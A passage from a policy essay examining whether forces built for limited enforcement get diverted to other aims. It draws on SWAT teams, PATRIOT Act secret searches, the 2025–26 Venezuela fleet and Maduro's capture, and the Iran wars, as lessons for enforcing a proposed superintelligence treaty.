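Either group can make force easier to justify by overstating the threat, and no one has to lie for this to happen. An analyst who misses a real danger may lose their job, whereas one who warns of a false danger can usually say that caution was sensible. With superintelligence, the incentive to warn would be enormous, and a government with other reasons for attacking could easily hide them by joining those who were sincerely alarmed.

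### Military strength and the use of force

The most direct evidence about war comes from *A Very Sharp Sword* (Fordham 2004), a study of American decisions to use force. Many scholars of international relations expect better military capabilities to make force more attractive, and Fordham found that greater capabilities did increase how often the United States used it.

States may have forces and use them because they arm when they expect to fight. If a government foresees a war and builds a fleet for it, the fleet and the war will appear together even though the fleet did not make the war more likely. Fordham therefore looked for effects in both directions. He found that past uses of force influenced what the country built afterwards, but found less evidence that decision makers could anticipate what they would need. If leaders are poor at foreseeing wars, arming in anticipation can't explain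 most of the link between having a force and using it.

That is a fairly good answer, but other explanations remain. A threat or a long-standing ambition may lead a country both to arm and to fight. The United States is also unusual in doing most of its fighting far from home, where the cost of deployment matters a great deal. A country whose disputes are mainly with its neighbours can often send its forces by road.

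Fordham's study has a more serious gap on the question of diversion. He measured how often the country used force, and a military that fights more often might still be doing what its founders built it for. His result supports the idea that a country uses force more often when force is easier to use, but it doesn't show how much of the extra force served ends that nobody had mentioned when Congress paid for the ships.

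The years after the Cold War suggest that capability doesn't fully explain the use of force either. The United States cut its active-duty forces from about 2.1 million people in 1989 to about 1.4 million a decade later. Over the same period it fought in Panama, Iraq, Somalia, Bosnia and Kosovo. Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours military restraint, argues that many American policymakers saw the Soviet collapse as a unique opportunity to reshape the world. In the terms of the model, the expected harm from retaliation had fallen sharply, so a smaller military could do more. The comparison is loose, because new crises also appeared in the 1990s, but it suggests that changes other than new weapons can lead to new wars. A treaty that made retaliation less likely could have a similar effect, though presumably a much smaller one.

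### SWAT teams

Police forces give researchers many more cases to count than wars do. American departments created most of their SWAT (special weapons and tactics) teams in the late 1960s and 1970s to deal with riots, terrorists, hostage-takers and barricaded gunmen. Such emergencies are rare, so a typical team had expensive equipment and little to do.

Kraska and Kappeler (1997), in *Militarizing American Police*, surveyed 690 state and local law enforcement agencies that served at least 50,000 people and had at least 100 officers, and 79% replied. The average paramilitary team went out about 13 times a year in the early 1980s and roughly four times as often by 1995. Of the 25,201 call-outs that departments reported for 1995, 76% were to carry out warrants, mostly in drug raids. About a fifth were for the emergencies the teams had been created to handle. (The exact share is uncertain because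 the paper gives barricaded suspects as 13.4% of the total, but its count works out to 15.4%.) Departments reported 23 terrorism call-outs nationwide.

A fifth of 50-odd call-outs is ten or eleven emergencies per team, which is close to a team's total call-outs in the early 1980s. So the teams had probably kept their original job and added a much bigger one.

As with armies, departments may have created teams because they already wanted them for other uses. The proportion of departments with a team rose from 59% in 1982 to 89% in 1995, and a town that set one up in 1992 may have wanted it for drug raids from the beginning. *Militarizing Mayberry and Beyond* (Kraska and Cubellis, 1997) found the same growth in smaller places, where many teams were new. But Kraska and Kappeler also separately examined 193 departments that had had teams since 1980 and kept complete records. Those teams' call-outs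 rose by 538%, from 13 a year to 83. Most of these teams existed before the boom in drug raids, so departments are unlikely to have founded them in expectation of it.

The interviews partly explain how this happened. The drug war of the late 1980s required police to serve far more warrants than before, and most teams "enthusiastically accepted" the work. Several commanders said that money confiscated in raids sometimes paid for new equipment, so the new work helped to enlarge the force that did it. One large department in the south-west cut back from 500 raids a year because they had become too dangerous. In one shoot-out, its officers had fired through an apartment wall and riddled a baby's cot next door with bullets while the family was out. Former members of the team then formed a narcotics unit and took over the warrants.

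The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns against heavily armed policing, later examined the teams' deployments in 2011 and 2012. The Nation's *SWAT Teams Armed With Military Equipment* describes the ACLU's sample of 818 incident reports from 20 departments in 11 states, obtained through public-records requests. Only 7% of the deployments were for hostages, barricades or active shooters, while 62% were drug searches. This does not prove that the share of emergencies had fallen since 1995, because the sample of departments is small and possibly unrepresentative, and the categories differ a little. Still, two very different methods both show that the original emergencies are a small minority of the teams' work.

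NPR (2014) reports an ACLU finding that police used armoured vehicles obtained with Department of Homeland Security grants most often for drug raids, not for terrorist attacks or school shootings. When police cited the possible presence of a weapon as a reason for sending a SWAT team, they found weapons only 35% of the time. Police probably exaggerated some of these threats deliberately, but the same figure could result from a low standard of evidence. A one-in-three chance of a gun is a decent reason to bring body armour, so an officer who prepares for a gun and finds none has not necessarily exaggerated anything.

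None of this fits the definition of diversion perfectly, because no law confined the teams to hostage situations and serving a warrant is ordinary police work. The police would have served many of those warrants anyway, perhaps by sending detectives to knock on the door. Having the teams changed how officers entered people's homes, probably more than it changed how many they entered.

### Secret searches after September 2001

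The original justification is much clearer for the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Section 213 lets federal agents search a home or office in secret and tell the occupant later, normally within 30 days. According to EFF, a digital-rights group, the Justice Department said it needed this power to investigate terrorists without tipping them off.

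Agents have used delayed-notice search warrants mostly in drug cases. According to the U.S. Courts' *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report 2020*, federal courts received 19,478 requests in the year to September 2020, of which 71% concerned drug offences. The Congressional Research Service's *The USA PATRIOT Act at 20* (2021) reports that fewer than 250 terrorism investigations used the warrants that year, about 1% of the total. The share was even lower in 2013, when the Electronic Frontier Foundation counted 51 terrorism requests out of 11,129. The *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report 2023* records 16,987 requests in the year to September 2023. The three largest categories were drugs (72%), fraud (6%) and weapons (5%), and terrorism ranked below them.

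These figures are weaker evidence of diversion than they appear. Witmer-Rich warns in *The Rapid Rise of Delayed Notice Searches* (2014) that the official counts probably mix secret searches of homes with the tracking of cars and phones and the collection of emails. Much of the apparent growth may therefore reflect changes in how agents obtained permission for things they already did. A low share for terrorism is also to be expected if terrorism is rare. And section 213 covered every federal crime from the start, so drug searches were within its mandate. Some legislators saw this at the time. Jerrold Nadler, whose district included the World Trade Center site, asked what searches in all criminal investigations had to do with terrorism.

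Before the attacks, the Justice Department had sought explicit authority for secret searches, and in 2000 legislators removed it from a bill that dealt partly with methamphetamine. A year later the Senate passed the PATRIOT Act, which included that authority, by 98 votes to 1. Agents' reasons for wanting secret drug searches had hardly changed, but the searches had become much easier to justify. Witmer-Rich shows that some courts had allowed secret searches since the 1980s, so some of the later ones would have happened anyway. Even so, this is about as close as real politics gets to lowering one barrier in the model while the others stay the same. Governments drafting an emergency treaty on superintelligence would also have long-standing aims of their own, and would be under similar pressure to sign quickly.

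### From police to armies

Police raids are weak evidence about war because police face almost no retaliation and can easily get permission. A raided household cannot respond with sanctions or military force as a country can, and in 2020 judges turned down only 16 of those 19,478 requests for delayed notice. The model predicts many extra uses under these conditions. A government considering an attack on another country usually risks much more retaliation and finds the attack much harder to justify, so the SWAT figures don't imply that four-fifths of an enforcement fleet's missions would be diversions.

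Diverting a force is more attractive when the target is weak and isolated and the ships are already offshore, as they were in the Caribbean before the United States captured Venezuela's president. It is least attractive against a target with nuclear weapons, so North Korea, Yudkowsky's example of a country that might build a rogue data centre, is among the less likely victims.

Some police departments have resisted wider use of their SWAT teams. Kraska and Kappeler estimated that about 10% of teams had stayed true to their original purpose, and seven departments reported sharply reducing their teams' activity after officers shot innocent people or one another. In Minnesota, new rules and closer scrutiny followed after a police officer killed Amir Locke during a no-knock raid in Minneapolis in 2022. *Minn. Sees Sharp Decline in Police No-Knock Warrants in 2024* (2025) reports that police requests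 for no-knock warrants fell from 89 in 2023 to 19 in 2024. The numbers are small and cover only two years, but making these raids harder to justify seems to have been enough to reduce requests without disbanding any SWAT teams.

Some armed forces have also kept to their purpose for decades. American troops have been in South Korea since the armistice of 1953 without attacking the North, and the Multinational Force and Observers has monitored the peace between Egypt and Israel in the Sinai since 1982 without joining a war. Such cases rarely enter the discussion because they give historians little to write about. Estimating how often diversion happens would require a list of all the forces that governments assembled for a limited purpose, not only the famous abuses, and a count of how many they diverted.

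Some of the quiet cases are less reassuring than others. In Korea, the likely retaliation against Seoul has always been a strong reason not to attack. The Sinai force has light weapons and fewer than two thousand people, so it would be useless for most other ends even if its members wanted to divert it. A force able to destroy hidden data centres would not have that limitation.

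## Venezuela: the counter-drug deployment and the capture of Maduro

In the second half of 2025 the United States gathered a fleet in the Caribbean, saying its purpose was to fight drug smuggling. The fleet was large and well armed enough to be diverted to other ends. Within five months American commandos had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and by the following August President Trump had announced American control of a large share of the country's oil.

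### From drug boats to Caracas

The US Coast Guard and Navy have chased smugglers in these waters for decades. They order a boat to stop, fire warning shots, shoot out the engines if necessary, and arrest the crew. In early 2025 the Trump administration began preparing to kill the crews instead. *Killing Spree*, by Isacson and Walsh of the Washington Office on Latin America (WOLA), a human-rights group that wants the strikes stopped, traces the steps. In February the State Department listed the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua as a terrorist organisation. On 25 July Trump signed a secret directive allowing military force against 24 Latin American criminal groups, and on 5 August Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued the order on how to choose targets. Ships began moving to the Caribbean in large numbers that month.

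On 2 September, special forces destroyed a boat with 11 people aboard between Venezuela and Trinidad and Tobago. Two people survived the first blast and were clinging to the wreckage when the commander ordered a second strike, which killed them. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said of smugglers the next day, "What will stop them is when you blow them up." He argued that arresting them does not work because cartels budget for losing about 2% of their cargo.

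Hegseth named the campaign Operation Southern Spear on 13 November. The Lead Inspector General's *Operation Southern Spear* (2026), a quarterly report to Congress led by the Pentagon's watchdog, gives the campaign's public purpose as disrupting the flow of narcotics from groups the president has designated as terrorists. The mission statement and the full list of groups are secret. The aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford arrived in November. Isacson and Walsh cite a Washington Post calculation that the ships in the region made up about 10% of the Navy's deployed fleet. They were the largest naval force there since the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962.

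In December the campaign turned to oil. American forces seized the tanker Skipper off Venezuela on the 10th. On the 16th Trump announced a blockade of sanctioned tankers, to last until Venezuela returned the oil, land and other assets that he said it had stolen. Late in the month the CIA hit a Venezuelan dock with a drone, the first known American attack on the country's soil of the campaign. The Independent's *US strikes three more alleged drug boats* counts 33 boat strikes and at least 110 deaths by the end of the year.

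Early on 3 January 2026, special forces and federal agents captured Maduro and his wife, Cilia Flores, in Caracas and took them to New York. No Americans died. *The Law of Deposing Nicolás Maduro* (Anderson, 2026) notes that attacks on Venezuelan bases, ports and airports during the raid reportedly killed about 75 people.

### A Russian flag in the Atlantic

The blockade soon drew in Russia. In December the Coast Guard had tried to board the Bella 1, an empty tanker under American sanctions, as it approached Venezuela. The ship fled into the Atlantic. During the chase the crew painted a Russian flag on the hull. Russia registered the ship as the Marinera and asked Washington to leave it alone. American forces boarded it anyway on 7 January, between Iceland and Scotland, with British help. The Munro, the Coast Guard cutter that had tracked it, had been catching cocaine smugglers in the Pacific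 a few weeks earlier.

Washington argued that the ship had no valid nationality when the Coast Guard first hailed it, so a new flag could not protect it. Russia replied that no state may use force against a ship properly registered in another country. Just Security's *"In Focus" Syllabus Supplements* (2026) lists analyses of the seizure under both the peacetime law of the sea and the law of naval warfare. Which law applies matters because a navy at war may capture neutral ships on grounds that are not available in peacetime.

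The United States released two Russian crew members, and the confrontation went no further at the time. Nobody had suspected the Marinera of carrying drugs. Few people who supported the destruction of speedboats in September can have expected US forces to board a ship flying a nuclear power's flag in January.

### Venezuela after the raid

Since 2019 the United States had recognised an opposition-led legislature as Venezuela's legitimate government, but after capturing Maduro it did not hand power to the opposition. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president. Trump said the United States would "run" the country, and Anderson writes that the administration meant to control Rodríguez through the blockade of oil exports and perhaps further attacks. Her government at first demanded Maduro's return. According to The Citizen's *Venezuela's Maduro to test US courts' reluctance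 to apply international law*, officials later went quiet about it and cooperated more with Washington.

On 28 August Trump announced an oil deal with Venezuela. Business Standard's *Trump announces 'biggest oil deal in world history' with Venezuela* quotes his claim that it gave the United States majority control of more than 65 billion barrels of reserves, about a fifth of Venezuela's total. Venezuela described it as the development of 17 oilfields, with more than $100 billion of investment and an estimated $209 billion in tax revenue for the state, according to Ynetnews' *US and Venezuela strike massive oil deal covering 65 billion barrels*. Sputnik's *El control de los hidrocarburos está en manos del Estado venezolano* (2026) reports that Rodríguez has since told the National Assembly that the Venezuelan state still controls its oil. When Trump made the announcement, the White House had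 not named the companies or explained how the control would work, so it is hard to tell which description is more accurate.

Venezuela still has no date for an election. The Rio Times' *Venezuela Still Has No Election Date* (2026) reports that Washington wants the country to renew its supreme court first and then its electoral authority. Rodríguez would then declare the presidency vacant, which would begin a six-month period for calling a vote. In October Rubio said that the United States had "significant influence" over the talks between Rodríguez's side and the opposition, and could use sanctions to hold her government to its promises. Seelke writes in *Venezuela's Post-Maduro Political Transition And U.S. Policy* that officials have mentioned late 2027 or early 2028 for the election. The opposition leader María Corina Machado, who returned from exile on 25 October, wants it in 2027.

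The boat strikes continued. Isacson and Walsh counted 67 boats struck and 221 people killed by 14 July 2026. Southern Command, the US military headquarters for the region, paused the strikes in late June to review its targeting and to help after two earthquakes in Venezuela, and resumed them in August. CBS News' *U.S. military blows up alleged drug-smuggling boat in Caribbean Sea* puts the death toll at at least 246 after a strike on 30 November. Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026) describes that strike as the 73rd attack the government has disclosed.

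### Which forces did both jobs

Isacson and Walsh write that some of the ships supporting Southern Spear also supported the Caracas raid and the boarding of tankers. The clearest example is the Iwo Jima, an assault ship that carries marines and helicopters. It is on the inspector general's list of Southern Spear ships, and it took Maduro aboard after his capture. Helicopters from the Gerald R. Ford carried the team that boarded the tanker Skipper. Joint Special Operations Command, which runs the military's most secretive units, carried out both the first boat strike and the raid.

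The intelligence work overlapped too. The Defense Intelligence Agency told the inspector general that it had redirected its work in the region since August 2025 to support Southern Spear. That work covered smuggling routes, the influence of foreign states and signs of unstable governance, and the last two would also be useful to anyone planning to replace a government.

The fleet was also much bigger than the boat strikes required. The New York Times studied the videos, consulted military experts, and concluded that drones and gunships were carrying out the strikes. These aircraft can fly from land, and the military has based some in El Salvador and Puerto Rico. Many of the ships left in early 2026, yet the number of boats struck rose from 12 in the first quarter to 19 in the second. By mid-July, 44 of the 63 attacks that Isacson and Walsh counted had taken place in the eastern Pacific, while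 the big naval build-up was in the Caribbean.

Meanwhile the Coast Guard, the service that seizes the cocaine, went from an average of five cutters a day in the operation's area in August and September 2025 to only about two by the spring. Its drug seizures were 36% lower in the six months from October 2025 than in the same months a year earlier. Isacson and Walsh found little or no effect on the American cocaine market. The drop in seizures could still mean that fewer smugglers were sailing, and an official quoted in Seapower's *Officials Provide Progress Update on Operation Southern Spear* calls the campaign's results "simply undeniable". But sending an aircraft carrier while letting the number of cutters fall would be an odd choice for a government that cared most about cocaine.

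The spending suggests the same, though less clearly. The inspector general estimated that the boat-strike campaign cost about $647 million from September 2025 to March 2026. The Costs of War Project at Brown University estimated $4.7 billion from August to March for the strikes, related operations and the raid together. By the end of June the official figure for the strikes had risen to $820.9 million. Columbia Gorge News reports a lower outside estimate from Elaine McCusker, a former Pentagon comptroller, of about $3 billion up to late July, including the raid. The official cost of the strikes is therefore between about a seventh and a little over a quarter of the outside estimates of the total. Some of the gap may be because the outside estimates include the cost of ships that the Navy would have been running anyway.

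Three of the ships moved again in late June, this time to bring relief after the earthquakes. This was technically a diversion too, because earthquake relief has nothing to do with drugs and the ships were used because they were nearby, but nobody seems to have objected.

### Was the raid legal?

The Security Council had not approved the raid, so the United States needed a valid claim of self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. Its ambassador to the UN, Mike Waltz, invoked Article 51 without saying why it applied. Anderson reconstructs the likely argument from what the administration had already said about the boats:

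1. Smuggling drugs into the United States, together with Tren de Aragua's other hostile acts, amounts to an armed attack.
2. Tren de Aragua works for Maduro's government.
3. A state is responsible for what groups under its direction or control do.
4. So Venezuela attacked the United States, which may use force in reply.

The rule about state responsibility is ordinary international law, but the rest of the argument is weak. The United States has long maintained that an armed attack must cause direct physical harm of the kind that weapons cause, partly so that other countries cannot treat American sanctions as an attack. Drug users mostly buy willingly, and smugglers do not want to kill their customers. American intelligence agencies concluded in April 2025 that Maduro's government was probably not directing Tren de Aragua. Self-defence must also be necessary, and Anderson doubts that removing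 Maduro while leaving his government in place would have dealt with the supposed threat.

Waltz also called the raid a law-enforcement operation, but a government generally may not enforce its laws inside another country without that country's consent. The soldiers also could not claim that they were only protecting the arresting agents, because American aircraft struck Venezuelan bases before anyone had threatened the agents. Trump's complaint that Venezuela had seized American oil assets may be fair, but the Charter does not let a state use force to recover property.

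The president has a stronger case under American law. Government lawyers in several administrations have argued that presidents may use force without congressional approval if it serves an important national interest and is too limited to count as a war. Anderson thinks a short raid arguably fits that description, but that the "second wave" Trump threatened, possibly with ground troops, would have been much harder to defend. A 1989 Justice Department opinion also concludes that the UN Charter does not bind the president under domestic law.

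The courts will probably never decide whether the raid was lawful. American judges have consistently allowed trials of people whom the government may have seized illegally abroad. They rejected an immunity claim by Manuel Noriega, the ruler of Panama, whom American troops captured after invading in December 1989. Maduro's main argument is also that he is immune as a head of state. On 30 November prosecutors asked the court to reject it, and The Rio Times' *US Prosecutors Say Maduro Has No Immunity* (2026) gives 17 December as the date for oral argument. If he loses, his trial will begin in June 2027.

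### What the government was trying to do

The US government describes the raid as the arrest of a wanted man. American prosecutors had charged Maduro in 2020 with trafficking cocaine alongside the FARC, a Colombian guerrilla army. He denies the charge. Two days after the raid, Trump told Congress that the Justice Department had expected Maduro to resist with extreme violence, so the arrest needed soldiers. On this account, the force was not diverted, because it was sent to fight drug traffickers and Maduro was one of the biggest.

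The charges against Maduro were five years old when the fleet arrived, which supports the official account. But a month before the raid, Trump pardoned Juan Orlando Hernández, a former president of Honduras. A New York jury had convicted Hernández of conspiring with traffickers who, according to prosecutors, brought more than 400 tons of cocaine into the United States. An administration interested only in stopping cocaine would hardly have freed him while preparing to seize Maduro.

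Another possibility is that a real drug mission turned into a campaign to remove Maduro and gain access to Venezuela's oil. Isacson and Walsh, relying on the Washington Post, write that Stephen Miller, the White House deputy chief of staff, first wanted covert strikes on traffickers, particularly in Mexico. His team began looking for another target after Mexico's own operations had curbed the cartels there. Since they started with Mexico, they were probably not looking for an excuse to overthrow Maduro. The boat strikes also continued for months after his capture, which would be strange if they had been only a cover story.

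Others think Trump meant to remove Maduro from the start and used drugs as the pretext. He spoke publicly of a "military option" for Venezuela in August 2017. In 2023 he said Venezuela had been ready to collapse when he left office, and that the United States would have taken it over and got all its oil. On 7 August 2025, two days after Hegseth's order on targets, the administration doubled its reward for Maduro's capture to $50 million. Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, told Vanity Fair that Trump wanted to keep blowing up boats until Maduro "cries uncle".

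The choice of country also fits this account. The Drug Enforcement Administration told the inspector general that it had no information indicating that Venezuela was a source of fentanyl, the drug behind many American overdoses. More than 80% of the cocaine on the American market comes from Colombia. But traffickers do move Colombian cocaine through Venezuela, so there was some reason to look for smugglers there.

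The first order to prepare Maduro's capture would be the best evidence of whether a drug mission was diverted or his removal was planned from the start. If the order came before the ships sailed in August, removal was probably part of the purpose all along. If it came in October and treated the fleet as an opportunity, the mission probably changed after it began. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said after the raid that it had taken months of planning and that the force was ready by early December. His account puts the start of planning no later than the autumn, which is compatible with either explanation. Attack of the Fanboy's *Why is Nicolás Maduro claiming immunity from U.S. drug charges?* mentions a December 2025 Justice Department memo concluding that a forcible capture would not prevent a trial, but by then the soldiers were nearly ready. An early plan would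 not prove much on its own, because armed forces plan many operations that nobody expects to order.

The secret mission statement and the July directive would also help. If they name only traffickers as targets, either the purpose changed later or someone was hiding it even within the U.S. government. If they name Maduro's government as a target, the public account of the mission was false from the start.

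Trump's remarks about oil are less conclusive than they seem. He could have sent the fleet for other reasons and taken advantage of the oil afterwards, so the August deal is weak evidence of why he sent it. His blockade announcement is better evidence, because he made the return of oil assets a condition more than two weeks before the raid. The most likely explanation is probably that some officials wanted to kill traffickers, some wanted Maduro gone and Trump wanted the oil, and all of them could support the same fleet.

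### Was it diversion?

The arrest is the hardest part to classify. An official who believed that Maduro led a drug cartel could see his capture as part of disrupting the flow of drugs. In November 2025 the State Department had listed the Cartel of the Suns, which it said Maduro headed, as a terrorist group. But after the capture, prosecutors revised the indictment and stopped describing the cartel as an actual organisation. The government also seems to treat operations on land as separate from Southern Spear. The raid had its own name, Operation Absolute Resolve. In June, the US military coordinated with Rodríguez's forces on an airstrike that killed Tren de Aragua's leader inside Venezuela, and the inspector general lists that strike as separate from Southern Spear too.

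Controlling Venezuela's oil exports and influencing when it votes are much further from the stated purpose, since neither does much to stop cocaine. But the Pentagon also describes Southern Spear as meant to "ensure stability and security across the Western Hemisphere", which, like "foreign policy" in the export-control law, covers almost anything a president might want to do. In September, officials talked to the public about drug boats, and by that standard the use of the fleet for oil was outside the mandate.

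The build-up condition is easier to meet, although the United States could have removed Maduro without any drug mission. It used about 26,000 troops to capture Noriega in Panama, roughly half of them already stationed there. It needed far fewer in Venezuela, partly because the ships, aircraft and intelligence were already in place. The drug mission also supplied the legal argument, because, as Anderson points out, the case for the raid follows readily from the case for the boat strikes.

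Even if the drugs were a pretext, the drug mission made the raid easier to justify and probably easier to carry out. A president can move ships without a vote in Congress, so Trump could probably have sent the same fleet openly to overthrow Maduro. But he had campaigned against new foreign wars, and would have had to defend one for months before it began. The Dominican Republic and Trinidad and Tobago, which appear to have given logistical support to the boat strikes, might have been more reluctant to help with regime change. There is no good way to estimate how much less likely the raid would have been without the drug mission.

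This is only one case, and it does not carry over directly to a ban on superintelligence. A single government wrote the mandate for Southern Spear, kept it secret and could change it overnight, whereas a treaty would have a public text and other members who could complain. Venezuela was also an unusually tempting target, with weak defences, few allies willing to fight for it and the largest oil reserves in the world.

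The legal argument is a closer parallel. The administration stretched the UN Charter's self-defence article to cover a harmful product, and Anderson asks whether selling tobacco might then count as an armed attack too. Senator Adam Schiff said the secret memo justifying the boat strikes was "broad enough to authorize just about anything". The draft superintelligence treaty stretches the same article to cover a data centre, though for a far better reason if superintelligence is as dangerous as the treaty's drafters think.

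The speed of events also makes a review hard to design. The raid came only four months after the first boat strike. The inspector general's first report on Southern Spear came out in May 2026, and by then Maduro had been in a Brooklyn jail for four months.

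## Iran: nuclear enforcement and the war of 2026

People who want an enforced ban on superintelligence cite Iran as proof that governments already enforce similar bans. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes the American bombing of Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as a limited strike and a precedent for enforcing a treaty. Scher and colleagues support the military article of their 2025 draft treaty with a longer list that includes United Nations sanctions, the 2015 nuclear agreement, the Stuxnet cyberattack and the same bombing. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a much larger war, which killed Iran's supreme leader on its first day and is still going on.

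American and Israeli governments had feared an Iranian bomb for more than twenty years, so the nuclear aim was probably more than a pretext. That makes Iran a better test than Venezuela of whether a sincere enforcement effort keeps to its purpose.

### From inspections to bombs

In 2002 an exile group revealed that Iran was secretly building a plant at Natanz to enrich uranium. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power stations need a share of a few per cent, while about 90% suits a bomb. IAEA inspectors arrived in 2003 and found that Iran had hidden nuclear work for 18 years. In 2006 the agency's board sent the case to the UN Security Council, which had imposed four rounds of sanctions by 2010.

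Stuxnet struck Natanz around the end of that period. Scher and colleagues note that the United States and Israel reportedly built it together. Outside analysts estimated that it destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. It killed nobody and no war followed, so it is probably the best example of narrow enforcement on the list. But Iran replaced the centrifuges and kept enriching.

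Under the agreement of July 2015, Iran capped uranium enrichment at 3.67%, gave up most of its stockpile and admitted inspectors to far more of its programme. In return, other countries lifted most nuclear sanctions. The International Atomic Energy Agency repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. President Trump withdrew the United States anyway in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran began breaking the limits a year later and was enriching to 60% by April 2021. Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of UN sanctions in late summer 2025.

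The IAEA estimated that by mid-June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026), that would be enough for as many as ten weapons if enriched further. The stockpile was therefore a real nuclear risk to enforce against, though the United States, one of the enforcers, had been the first to abandon the nuclear agreement with Iran.

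### June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025. The United States joined on 22 June, bombing the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, and a ceasefire followed two days later.

The US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025* (2025) to the Security Council stated that the US raid aimed to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium and to stop it from getting and using a nuclear weapon. It described the raid as "directed solely against the Iranian nuclear programme". The letter set no condition for stopping, since the raid was already over, but it reserved a right to respond to future attacks or threats.

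The American raid matched this description. The bombers hit three nuclear sites and went home. When Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar the next day, Trump announced a ceasefire instead of hitting back. This is evidence against the view that a great power can't stop after one night.

Israel's campaign had wider aims than the limited American strike. *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025* (2025), from Israel's Mission to the United Nations, named Iran's ballistic missiles along with its nuclear work. Israeli forces also killed generals and nuclear scientists, and bombed missile launchers, the state broadcaster and Evin prison in Tehran. The American strike took one night of the twelve-day war, and it benefited from the nine days Israel had already spent destroying air defences.

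### The war of 2026

Trump announced the second war in a video on 28 February. NDTV's *How Trump's Stated Reasons, Goals And Timeline For Iran War Have Shifted* records that he promised to deny Iran a nuclear weapon, destroy its missiles and missile factories, and annihilate its navy. He also told Iranians to take over their government. Israel's ambassador to the UN, Danny Danon, gave a similar list that day, with the threat from the Iranian regime first and the nuclear programme second, according to the United Nations transcript.

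On 2 March the White House (2026) sent Congress a report on the targets so far, which listed missile sites, equipment for laying sea mines, air defences, and command and control, but no nuclear sites. The attackers did hit some nuclear sites. IntelliNews' *Iran writes to UN Security Council over strikes on nuclear sites* (2026) describes an Iranian complaint about two strikes on Natanz on 1 March and another on a building 350 metres from the working reactor at Bushehr. RealClearPolitics' *Trump Warns Iran at Reagan Forum* (2026) reports that by December Trump was claiming that more than 13,000 military targets had been destroyed and all 159 of the Iranian navy's ships sunk. Nuclear sites can have been only a tiny part of that total.

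The conditions for stopping were vague. The White House told Congress that American forces would stay ready to act until Iran's government "ceases being a threat". Lopez reports in *Trump* that the president promised in an April address to continue until "our objectives are fully achieved". Inspectors can check whether a centrifuge hall works, but not whether the attacker still feels threatened, so that judgment is left to the attacker.

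In June, Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed an initial memorandum to end the war. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) reports that it required Iran at minimum to dilute its enriched uranium, while the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. *US envoys had 'positive' discussions in Qatar on Iran* (Gungor, 2026) adds that negotiators had 60 days to settle the rest, including nuclear checks and the full reopening of the Strait of Hormuz. After the war began, Iran had largely closed the strait, which carried about a fifth of the world's oil. The United States resumed large-scale strikes on 8 July, accusing Iran of breaking the terms on the strait, and later turned to economic pressure, according to TASS's *US waiting for Iran's next move on ending war*.

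In early December the war is in its tenth month and the American blockade of Iran's ports is in its seventh. Swan's *Trump calls Iran war's political toll a 'small price to pay'* reports that daily fighting over the strait is the most intense since the summer. An American F-16 crashed there on 4 December, for reasons still unclear. Hours later Trump said the United States could go back in "very quickly, very soon", which Israeli leaders are pressing it to do. But Fakti's *Trump Awaits Steps from Iran to End the War* reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio saw no need for new military action at this stage, and that Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have discussed restarting talks with Vice President JD Vance.

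### How the aims changed

The political aims moved a good deal during the war:

- On 2 March Rubio said the United States had struck because Israel was about to attack and Iran would have retaliated against American forces. The next day Trump said that Iran had been about to strike first.
- On 6 March Trump demanded "UNCONDITIONAL SURRENDER", followed by the selection of acceptable leaders. A week later he said it did not matter whether Iran said it had surrendered, as long as the United States was dominant.
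- On 23 March Trump said there was "automatically a regime change", because the previous leaders were dead.
- By late June he had stopped talking about helping the regime's opponents and was calling Iran's surviving leaders pragmatic.
- By August reopening the strait was a main goal. Trump had at times suggested that it would somehow become American territory and that the United States might charge ships a toll.
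- On 1 December he said he was not seeking a change of leadership, but would not object to one.

News organisations have mostly described these aims as shifting. AP's *After six months of Iran war, US goals have shifted* (2026) points out that the strait was not an original objective. The Wall Street Journal's *We Parsed Trump's Shifting Rhetoric on the Iran War* found that Trump had dropped or changed several aims, though he was more consistent about the nuclear one. The administration maintains that its aims have not changed, as in the White House's *President Trump's Clear and Unchanging Objectives Drive Decisive Success Against Iranian Regime* (2026).

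The administration is partly right. KIOS's *How Trump's Iran war objectives have shifted over time* (2026) notes that cabinet members kept to four military aims, which were to leave Iran with no nuclear weapon, no navy, no missile arsenal and no means of making more missiles. But three of those four were missing from the American letter of June 2025. The aims therefore widened most between the two wars, and rules that apply only once the bombing has started would have come too late to prevent that.

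Reopening the strait widened the war's aims in a different way. Iran closed the strait because it was under attack, and the United States then had to fight to reopen it. Even a government that cared only about uranium could have ended up with that extra aim, but charging a toll is harder to explain as a result of that concern.

Rubio's account of 2 March, if right, also matters for a coalition. It means that an ally with broader aims could set the date of the war, and that the United States joined partly because it expected retaliation even if it stayed out.

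### One threat or several

The governments argue that the missiles protected the nuclear programme. Rubio said that Iran was making 100 ballistic missiles a month and trying to reach a "place of immunity", where it could do so much damage to the region that nobody would dare touch its nuclear work. The US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026* (2026) likewise says that Iran had massively expanded missile production since June 2025 to shield its efforts to rebuild the programme. Missiles could also deliver a nuclear warhead.

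This argument is serious because a country that wants to keep the option of bombing a forbidden site has to worry about weapons that would make the bombing too dangerous. The same would apply to a rogue data centre surrounded by missiles.

The argument for attacking the leadership is that bombs destroy buildings but not the knowledge of how to rebuild them. If the government still wants a weapon, the enforcer may have to strike again every few years, and replacing the government can look like the only permanent solution. The US letter relied heavily on the regime's character and its conduct since 1979. But this reasoning would justify regime change in nearly any enforcement against a determined state.

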